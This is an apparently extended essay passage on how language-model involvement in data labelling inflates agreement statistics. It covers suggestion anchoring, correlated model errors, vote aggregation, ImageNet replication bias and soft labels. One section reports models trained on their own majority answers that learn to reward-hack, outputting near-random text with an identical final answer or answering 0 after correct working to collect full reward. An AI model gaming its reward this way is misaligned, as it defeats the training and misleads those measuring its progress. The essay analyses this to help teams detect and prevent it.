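Language models now do part of the labelling in many projects. A model may suggest labels for people to correct, annotators may consult one without telling anyone, or several models may label the same items and vote. In each case, labels that look independent can come from a single source, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

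### Correcting a model's suggestions

Suppose that two annotators are each right on 90% of comments when they work alone, with independent errors, so they agree on 82%. The team then shows both of them a model's suggested label, which is right 85% of the time. On each comment, each annotator accepts the suggestion unread with probability 0.8 and otherwise labels as before. Each annotator's accuracy falls to

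0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.86

When the suggestion is right, each annotator is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, so they agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1% of those comments. When the suggestion is wrong, an annotator can be right only by reading the comment, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. They then agree on 0.18² + 0.82² = 70.5%, nearly always on the wrong label. Overall agreement is

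0.85 × 0.961 + 0.15 × 0.705 = 0.92

For 10,000 comments, the suggestions have these effects:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 90% | 86% |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 92% |
| Kappa, if half the comments are toxic | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Labels differ | 1,800 | 776 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 1,012 |

If an expert settles every dispute correctly, the finished dataset contains ten times as many errors as before, although kappa now passes the strictest common threshold.

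A better model only partly solves this. If the suggestions were right 95% of the time, each annotator's accuracy would rise to 94%, but there would still be 340 comments that both annotators got wrong. A team with one annotator per comment would benefit from such suggestions, but a team that pays for two so that their disagreements expose errors would have more errors than without the model, though it would need fewer expert decisions.

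Real annotators accept suggestions readily. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions, while three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One group saw them as a list of tags, another as a list disclosed as coming from AI, and the third as highlighted options in the form.

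When annotators did not see GPT-4's suggestions, 40% of the labels it had proposed were chosen by at least three of the five annotators. When they did see them, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to 28–38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the suggested options. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises agreement statistics.

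GPT-4's suggestions also changed the conclusion an analyst would draw about why these New Yorkers got vaccinated. In the control group's majority labels, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal reason for a vaccine decision, with four uses. In the group that saw a plain list of suggestions, it had 19 uses and tied for second most common.

GPT-4 also appeared to be much better at the task when the researchers scored it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The experiment can't show which labels were better, because the task is subjective and the unassisted annotators often disagreed. It also didn't test experts, who may be harder to sway. But the annotators who saw suggestions took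 no less time than the control group and did about as well on comprehension questions, so they weren't simply clicking through the task. They also felt more confident, so asking them whether the suggestions helped would not have revealed the problem.

A team can measure this influence by hiding the suggestions on a random part of the data. It still generates them for that part, and compares how often the labels match them when annotators can and can't see them. Call these match rates m₁ and m₀. If annotators accept a share s of the suggestions unread and otherwise label as usual, then m₁ = s + (1 − s)m₀, so

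s = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

In the worked example, the labels match the suggestions on 78% of comments when the suggestions are hidden and 95.6% when they are visible, which gives s = 0.8. The formula counts every extra match as blind acceptance, but a suggestion can also help a careful reader notice something they had missed. An expert can check a sample from both parts to establish whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

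The hidden part also gives a fairer test of the suggestions. *DiPietro-Hazari Kappa* (DiPietro and Hazari, 2022) proposed a coefficient for judging suggested labels. It counts pairs of annotators who agree with the suggestion, subtracts pairs who agree with each other on a different label, and corrects for chance. In the example, both labels are equally common, so the chance correction cancels out. When two annotators can't see the suggestions, they both choose the suggested label on 69% of comments and both choose the other label on 13%, so the coefficient is 0.56. When they can see the suggestions, the figures are 91.7% and 0.5%, and the coefficient is 0.91. The suggestions are equally good in both cases, but annotators who can see them rarely both reject them.

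The same problem can arise after labelling if a model reviews the labels for inconsistencies and people revise them in response. A team should therefore calculate agreement before any such review. In their study of translated test questions, Thellmann and colleagues used a GPT-assisted consistency check but calculated reliability from the three annotators' original labels.

### Annotators who consult a model privately

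Even if a team hides model suggestions from its annotators, one working from home can paste each comment into a chatbot and copy the answer, and the agreement figures may not show it. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced the human annotators in a group with a language model, one at a time, and recalculated alpha after each replacement. They repeated this on many resampled sets of items and tested whether the change in alpha was small enough to ignore. It was for MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For PolitiFact, a collection of fact-checked statements, the test could not establish equivalence, though this doesn't prove that the model stood out. He and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a person, but their method also shows how hard it may be to detect an annotator who secretly uses one.

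In a hypothetical team of five annotators, four read carefully and label 90% of comments correctly, with independent errors. The fifth copies a model that is right on 85%. On average, the careful readers agree with their colleagues on 81% of comments and the copier on 78%, a gap that a manager could easily miss in a sample of 200 comments. If one of the careful readers starts copying the same model, the copiers' average rises to 83.5% and the remaining careful readers' average falls to 80%. The copiers then look like the best annotators on the team, as the keyword users did in the previous section.

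The manager could instead run the gold comments through a few popular models and note which ones each model gets wrong. A careful reader will sometimes make the same mistakes, but someone who repeats most of one model's mistakes has probably been copying it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several may not avoid dependence on a single source. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

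| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these connections. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

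The expected figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely. In practice some are more likely than others, so two models could often choose the same wrong answer even if they have nothing else in common. Whatever the cause, these matching errors are a problem for a team that wants independent votes. With only two labels, wrong answers always match, so the team needs to know how often the models are wrong on the same items.

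Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure of this called error consistency. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, independent errors would make them both right or both wrong on a share

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the items. If o is the share actually observed, error consistency is (o − e) / (1 − e). The formula has the same form as kappa, but the expected agreement comes from how accurate the models are instead of how often they use each label. It can therefore separate the two situations in the section on thresholds that had the same kappa of 0.81. Error consistency is 0 for the pair with 95% accuracy and independent errors, and 0.47 for the pair with 90% accuracy and shared errors. The catch is that the team needs gold labels to estimate the accuracies.

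The researchers extended the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, replacing the models that vote on labels with more capable ones will make each vote more accurate but less independent of the others.

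In the worst case, every model in a vote makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models answered the same 160 questions incorrectly in a test of over 12,000. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, so a vote would have been unanimous.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how much shared errors can cost. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For comparison, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of yes-or-no questions. (A team without an answer key would not know which single model to choose, so the vote may still have been its safest option.)

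The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group collectively knew the answers. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Choosing voters by how well they agree makes the problem worse. Suppose models A and B are each 90% accurate and make identical errors, while C is 80% accurate with independent errors. A and B always outvote C, so the majority is right 90% of the time. If the team replaces B with D, which is 85% accurate but errs independently of the others, the majority is right 94% of the time, even though average pairwise agreement falls from 83% to 74%. A team with a few hundred gold labels can look for voters that err independently by comparing the models' mistakes, and can start with models from different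 developers.

Differences between models are also useful when one model learns from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average and overtook the smaller ones. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy explained much of this correlation, which weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for them. The experiment did not vary similarity directly, so it can't prove that similarity caused the smaller gains.

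### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Voting by models is attractive because people need to look only at the cases on which the models disagree. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes such a workflow from the software company Explosion. The task is named entity recognition, or marking phrases that name things of a certain kind. The two test sets were posts from the forum Hacker News, with tools and technologies to mark, and news text, with people, organisations, products and places to mark.

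Three to five open-weight models label the text, and a coding assistant adds rules and lists of terms. An algorithm then combines everything into a label and a probability for each candidate phrase. People answer yes-or-no questions about uncertain phrases, the algorithm runs again with their answers, and people review what is still uncertain.

Honnibal compared the results with those of GPT 5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Before any human review, the combined labels did as well as the model's on one task and better on the other, at one twenty-fifth of the running cost. After 10 to 20 minutes of review, they had 50–60% fewer errors than the model's. These are good results for so little work, but the test sets were small and Explosion sells the platform that runs the workflow.

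The algorithm is a version of one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels and estimates how often each model confuses one label with another. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Models that often agree with the consensus get more weight. This works well if models err independently, but it can give too much weight to models that share errors.

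Suppose three models decide whether each of 1,000 phrases names a product, and half of the phrases do. Models A and B always give the same answer and are right on 85% of the phrases. Model C is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with them on 81.5%. The algorithm assumes that all errors are independent, in which case two models could always agree only if both were always right or both always wrong. It therefore estimates that A and B are 100% accurate and C is 81.5% accurate. It settles every disagreement in favour of A and B with full confidence, so the 150 phrases they got wrong never reach a reviewer, although C labelled about 142 of them correctly.

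Real models don't match perfectly, and the version that Explosion uses makes such extreme estimates less likely. But errors that most of the models share still tend to look certain. A reviewer also won't see a name that no model or rule marked, because it never became a candidate.

Honnibal acknowledges that the algorithm can give mixed results without gold data, and recommends making some. Some of the gold data should come from passages that people read from the beginning without the models' marks, so that they can find names the models missed. Checking a random sample of confident labels would also help to find mistakes the models share. Explosion's platform, Ellf, has a template for something similar. According to its *Directory*, a team that wants to replace one text classifier with another can have a person label "a blind sample of disagreements and random records", which takes about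 an hour.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

In the most extreme arrangement, one model supplies all the votes and then learns from the result. It answers each question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one, making such answers more likely. The target is agreement itself, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.

It works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve maths problems this way, using 32 answers to each question. On two of their three training sets, its accuracy on new problems peaked at about the same level as when the correct answers were the target. On all three, peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

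On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy rose at the usual rate for the first 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the model's agreement with itself jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. A model that does this receives the highest possible reward, just as two annotators paid for matching can earn the most by always answering "not harmful".

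*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model that reasoned correctly but gave useless final answers. The model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It also answered 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers received full reward because all the model's other attempts had also ended in 0.

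The early gains occur because the most common of many answers is usually more accurate than a single answer. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and its other answers are spread over many wrong ones, the vote rewards only the right answer, but when a wrong answer is the most common, the vote rewards that one instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a question under this reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

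That proof considers one question at a time, but real training updates the whole model on many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Mistakes therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel out. The researchers tested this by reversing some of the rewards that came from correct answers. They measured the effect with a cosine, which is 1 when the altered rewards push the model in the same direction as the correct ones, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and negative when they are opposed.

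| Rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by a rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The rule reversed the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. As in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, the pattern of the errors mattered much more than their number. The errors from majority voting behaved like random ones, with a cosine of 0.997.

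Even so, training on correct answers gave better results. After 20 steps of training on majority answers, the model's majority answer was right on 77.2% of a standard set of mathematics problems, up from 74.7%. The same model trained on correct answers reached 84.5%. In the run that used majority answers, the gap between the agreement reward and accuracy also grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while in the other run it stayed at 9 to 10. Both runs used the same model and were much shorter than the one that collapsed on DAPO, so they don't show that errors keep cancelling over hundreds of steps.

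In other experiments, agreement also rose faster than accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a model on 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of the model's answers that matched the majority rose much faster when it trained on majority votes than when it trained on correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it. A team that measured only agreement would have concluded that training on votes was better.

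Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority answers from the original model before training started, so the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the target. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar. However, fixing the answers may make training less effective, because Wilson and colleagues found that such answers were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided far less useful training signal. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when the researchers chose those problems by how consistent the model's answers were.

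*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it. With this method, the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable, whereas under ordinary voting it fell sharply. Another method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. But the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers, and that consensus gives no independent guarantee that they are correct.

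A small set of correct answers is a more independent check. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used their known answers only to decide when to stop training. At that stopping point, accuracy on all the other test sets was close to its best.

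## Filtering and merging labels by agreement

After annotators or models label a dataset, many items have several labels, some of which conflict. The team can drop the disputed items, take the majority label, send disputes to an expert, or keep every label. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman noticed that many published studies don't say clearly how they settled disputes, although the choice affects both which items are in the dataset and how they are labelled.

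### Four ways to handle disputed items

Dropping disputed items takes no extra work and removes labels that nobody could defend. Harvey and colleagues recommend dropping items that contain too little information to settle the label. If unclear instructions caused the dispute, they recommend improving the instructions instead.

Taking the majority label keeps every item and corrects careless mistakes. If five annotators are each right on 80% of comments and err independently, the majority is right on 94%. An expert can examine an item more closely than the annotators did, but if the question has no clear answer, the expert only adds another opinion. Keeping every label loses no information, but a program that must hide or show a comment needs a single answer. Three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed one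 gold label for each.

The coin-flip model from the section on thresholds allows a comparison. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 comments are easy and 200 are hard, and that annotators choose each label with equal probability on the hard ones. Suppose also that every comment has a right answer, which the expert always finds.

| Method | Comments kept | Hard comments kept | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, drop disputes | 900 | 100 (11%) | 50 wrong labels |
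| Three annotators, majority label | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 wrong labels |
| Two annotators, expert settles disputes | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50 wrong labels |
| Two annotators, keep both labels | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50 comments with both labels wrong |

Removing comments that annotators disagree on cuts the share of hard comments from 20% to 11%. Annotators agree on the remaining hard comments just as they do on the easy ones, but the labels on the hard ones are set by chance. Majority voting works worst on hard comments because combining three guesses produces another guess. It helps only on items where annotators do better than chance.

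A stricter filter gives cleaner labels but a less representative dataset. If the team keeps only comments on which five annotators agree, about 12 of the 200 hard comments remain, making up 1.5% of the filtered dataset. If the hard comments are mostly sarcastic, a model trained on this dataset will be trained on almost no sarcasm, though a fifth of the comments it has to classify may be sarcastic.

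Beigman Klebanov and Beigman still favour testing models only on agreed items. They argue that comparing two models on a hard item would be unfair because nobody can determine its correct label under the current guidelines. But they don't want researchers to forget the hard items, which show where the theory behind the guidelines needs work. A team can follow this advice by keeping disputed items in a separate file and reporting how many there are and what kinds of comment they contain.

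### Dropping annotators who disagree

A team can also filter by annotator, removing everyone whose labels agree poorly with the rest. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether this removes spammers, people who answer without doing the task. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 known spammers, had answered 16 questions about their work. The datasets' creators had identified the spammers by combining several quality checks.

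Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by their average kappa with everyone else and removed those at the bottom. They did the same with two other scores, MACE and CrowdTruth. MACE is a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator gives the true answer. CrowdTruth, by the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, counts disagreement less heavily on ambiguous items. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10%, and they did best at 2–4%. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

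The filters failed because spammers did not behave as expected. Most gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others more often than an honest annotator with unusual views does. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of labels fastest, even though its inventors are known for defending disagreement. These results come from only two datasets, both about opinions, so the filters may work better on factual questions. For opinions, attention checks and working times are a safer basis for removing annotators because neither depends on their views.

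### ImageNet and its replica

Selecting items by agreement can bias a dataset even when every annotator is honest and the noise in their answers averages out to zero. The best-documented case is a replica of ImageNet, the photo collection mentioned at the start. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the bias arose.

ImageNet's creators collected candidate photographs from image search engines such as Flickr's, then showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who selected the ones that matched a proposed label such as "goldfish". The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The creators kept only images with a high selection frequency, because an image that few workers select is probably confusing or mislabelled.

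In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether models would do as well on new images as on the old test images. For a fair comparison, the new images had to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. The team had about ten workers judge each new candidate image from Flickr and each image in a sample of the originals. It then matched the two sets category by category. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range too. The average selection frequencies were close, at 71% for the old images and 73% for the new, but models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

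Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads all ten times, so its record will be identical to a rigged coin's. Studying those ten flips again can't reveal the difference, but another ten flips would.

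The Flickr candidates were like the fair coins. They were worse on average than the ImageNet images, which had already passed a selection, so a Flickr image's high score was more likely to be due to luck than an ImageNet image's. This is regressional Goodhart, with the complication that luck raised the two groups' scores by different amounts.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 50% for Flickr and 60% for ImageNet. The matching treats two images as equal if seven of ten workers selected each, but the expected true frequency is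 9/14, or 64%, for the one from Flickr and 10/15, or 67%, for the one from ImageNet.

Under this model, if n workers judge each image, the true frequencies in the matched dataset follow a mixture:

p_matched(s) = n / (n + α + β) × p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × p_Flickr(s)

The reason is that matching accepts a candidate selected by k workers with a probability proportional to α + k. To reproduce ImageNet exactly, it would have to accept candidates in proportion to s. The votes k rise with s on average, but the constant α lets in some images however poor they are. With α = β = 2, the result depends on the number of workers like this:

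| Workers per image | Share that follows ImageNet | Share that follows the unfiltered Flickr pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 40 | 91% | 9% |
| 396 | 99% | 1% |

More workers reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it. The values of α and β are only illustrative, so Engstrom and colleagues also measured the real effect. They had 40 new workers judge each image, in grids that mixed ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 and Flickr images without identifying the source. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, which had previously appeared to lead by two points.

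Both figures were higher than in 2019, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers about twice as much and admitted only those with a good record. To rule out these changes as the cause of the deficit, they returned to the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise caused it. They also matched images on five workers' votes and checked the result against votes they had held back. The votes used for matching overstated the true selection frequency by two to three points.

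They then estimated how much accuracy models would lose if the match were correct. The average loss on the original replica was 11.7 points. Weighting the new images so that their remeasured frequencies matched ImageNet's reduced it to 5.7. Some bias remained because the remeasured frequencies were still noisy estimates, even with 40 workers. Correcting for it with the jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, lowered the loss to 4.6 points. Finally, they modelled the true frequencies directly, treating the votes as random draws, and got 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from the faulty match.

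The remaining 3.6 points could come from real differences between the old and new photographs, or from models having adapted too closely to the old test. They could also include more bias of the same kind, because the statistical model used for the correction doesn't account for some workers selecting more images than others. The correction also weakened one piece of evidence that models had not adapted too closely to the old test. Each point a model gained on ImageNet had gone with a gain of about 1.13 points on ImageNet-v2, but after correction the figure was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09.

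A team therefore can't check its selection with the same figure it used to select the items. Recht and colleagues had checked that their average selection frequencies matched, but the check used the votes that had decided which images to accept. A team has the same problem when it drops disputed comments and then calculates agreement on the rest. In the earlier example, the two annotators agree on 100% of the 900 remaining comments because the team removed every comment they disagreed on. A third annotator who finds the same comments hard would match the remaining labels on 850 of the 900, or 94%. The team can get a fair figure by asking new annotators to label a sample after the selection. If it can't afford that, it can set aside some of the votes at the start and use them only for the final check.

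### Hard-case bias

Hard items in the training data can also make a model worse at easy ones. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, call this hard-case bias and define it as the share of easy test items that the model gets wrong as a result.

Suppose a model separates toxic from harmless comments by drawing a line through a space of features, and 1,500 of its 10,000 training comments are hard. In the worst case, the hard comments all lie in a band on the toxic side of the correct line, and some easy toxic comments lie between the line and the band. The labels in the band are coin flips, so they rarely split evenly. A surplus of 77 "harmless" labels is only two standard deviations from an even split (2 × √1,500 ≈ 77). With that surplus, a model that minimises its training errors will move the line to the far side of the band, as long as this misclassifies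 fewer than 77 easy comments. It can then misclassify almost 1% of the 8,500 easy comments.

This worst case becomes less serious as the dataset grows, because chance surpluses grow only with the square root of the number of comments. With a million comments and the same share of hard ones, the bias is at most about 0.1%. But finding the line with the fewest errors takes too long on large datasets, so practical algorithms use faster methods. The voted perceptron, which was popular in language processing at the time, adjusts its line after every mistake and moves it further when the misclassified item is further away. Hard comments far from the correct line can therefore keep shifting the line towards them. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov proved that, for a simplified version of this algorithm, the worst-case bias stays the same however large the dataset is.

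A worst case may never occur in practice, so Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, looked for the bias in real data. Twenty students had read ten texts and marked, for the first appearance of each word, whether it was related in meaning to an earlier word. The task was subjective, with a kappa of 0.45. The researchers counted a word as easy if at least 17 of the 20 students marked it "related", or if at most two did. They counted it as hard if the majority was smaller, and set aside words with almost evenly split votes. They then trained a simple classifier on different parts of the data, in 25 random splits:

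| Training data | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy words only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard words | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard words only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding hard words to the training data lowered accuracy on easy words by 1.7 points and raised it on hard words by 1.1. If the test set had the same mix of easy and hard words as the data, accuracy would be about 72% with or without the hard words in training, so dropping them helps only a team that cares mainly about easy words.

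The researchers could also see how training on the hard words changed the classifier. It used two measures of how related words are, one based on a dictionary and one based on the words that appear around them in newspaper articles. The dictionary measure linked "deck", in a text about an observation deck, to "buy", because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and to buy someone can mean to bribe them. Most students saw no connection. After training on cases like this, the classifier gave the dictionary measure less weight and missed easy pairs such as "stall" and "market". The experiment used only two features and a linear classifier, so a large neural network might be able to distinguish the hard cases from the easy ones.

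By contrast, Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites a 2015 study by Emily Jamison and Iryna Gurevych in which training only on items with high agreement could make performance worse. Plank also objects that filtering wastes data. A team can find out whether filtering helps on its own data by training one model with the disputed items and one without, then testing both separately on easy and hard items.

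### Majority labels and minority readings

A single label makes most sense when the question has one correct answer. Plank, who opposes the routine use of single labels, accepts a majority vote for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. A single label is also easier to defend. A company can explain to a user why a comment breaks its rules, but it would struggle to explain why the comment scores 60% for breaking them.

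Others argue instead that disagreement often contains information. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that a sentence can have a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank prefers "human label variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that two labels can't both be right. In one of her examples, a person answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", which could reasonably count as a yes or a no. She cites a study of inferences between sentences that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

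Merging labels can produce one that no annotator gave. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition for models that learn from disagreement, includes two questions, one about having seen an alien craft and one about having seen an alien. Four annotators rated how close the questions were in meaning on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, suggests mild similarity, but two annotators thought the questions nearly equivalent and two thought them different.

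Majority voting removes minority readings more thoroughly as the number of voters grows. Suppose that 30% of readers find each of 1,000 comments offensive. If the team asks one random reader about each comment, about 300 comments get the label "offensive". With a majority vote of five readers, the number falls to about 163, and with 101 readers it is almost zero. This is an improvement if the 30% are mistaken, but if they are the people the comments are about, the dataset no longer records that anyone objected.

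*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which describes annotators as voters, mentions that some voting methods give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. When a method estimates reliability from agreement with the consensus, as the Dawid–Skene algorithm does, people with a minority reading have even less influence.

A single label suits datasets built with the prescriptive guidelines that Röttger and colleagues describe, while keeping every label suits datasets built with descriptive ones, which ask annotators for their own views. In either case, the team can publish the individual labels next to the merged one, as Plank recommends, so that other people can merge them differently.

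### Training on all the labels

A model can learn from all the labels if the team trains it on their proportions. When three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the majority label is "toxic", while the "soft label" is 60% toxic and 40% not toxic. Training on soft labels tends to make the model's predictions less confident where annotators disagreed.

Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the model's top choice. Researchers therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the annotators' proportions p:

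D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum runs over the possible labels. For the comment above, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 70% has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives it 95% has a divergence of 0.56. Both predict "toxic", so they are equally accurate on this comment.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on majority labels with models trained on soft labels from the same votes. It used ChaosNLI (judgments of whether one sentence follows from another), POPQUORN (politeness ratings) and the more disputed images from CIFAR-10H (small photographs).

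| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy: majority / soft | Divergence: majority / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.37 / 0.32 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10H | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.60 / 0.41 |

Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The divergence from the annotators' proportions fell on all three, by 13%, 16% and 32%. The paper gives 32% as the average, but that figure is for the photographs alone. Some fall is expected because training on soft labels directly reduces this divergence. The fall shows that the model can predict how people will disagree, which is useful if the disagreement is meaningful.

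Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found a similar pattern on all 10,000 CIFAR-10H images. Models trained on soft labels were right on 86.9% of images, compared with 85.7% for majority labels. The larger difference was in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points with majority labels and 2 with soft labels. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, had the highest accuracy, at 88.2%, but its calibration gap was almost 10 points.

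Soft labels work less well when there are few votes, because the proportions are unreliable. If 20% of all annotators would call a comment toxic, there is a one in three chance that none of five annotators will. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a model on one vote per image in each round, using a different vote in later rounds. With five votes per image, this model predicted the full range of annotators' answers better than one trained on soft labels. With all the votes, the two methods were about equal.

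Comparisons with a dataset's original labels can exaggerate the value of soft labels, because collecting more votes also corrects mistakes in those labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They had 480 people label images of digits, about six people per image, and trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On handwritten digits that annotators had disagreed about, one network matched the original label 72.5% of the time after training on original labels, 69.8% with new majority labels and about 74% with soft labels. The researchers concluded that soft labels improve accuracy, but that their main benefits are better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results across training runs.

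The second set of images came from a program that blended digits and labeled the results. The annotators' alpha on these images was 0.835, which passes the strictest common threshold, but their majority label differed from the program's on about a third of the images. A team that measured only agreement among annotators would have missed this discrepancy.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that several ways of using all the labels to make soft labels have helped on language tasks, but none has helped consistently across tasks. Plank wrote in 2022 that learning directly from unmerged labels had shown more promise for images than for text.

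Keeping every label also keeps the careless ones, so a team needs some way to tell mistakes from honest differences. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a dataset, VariErr, for which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then all four judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label is probably a mistake if its own annotator rejects it on second reading, and probably a legitimate reading if the annotator stands by it and others accept the explanation. The second round took 7,732 judgements for 500 items, so most teams could do it only for a sample. That sample should include items on which everyone agreed, because when all the annotators make the same mistake, the soft label gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, just as the majority label does.

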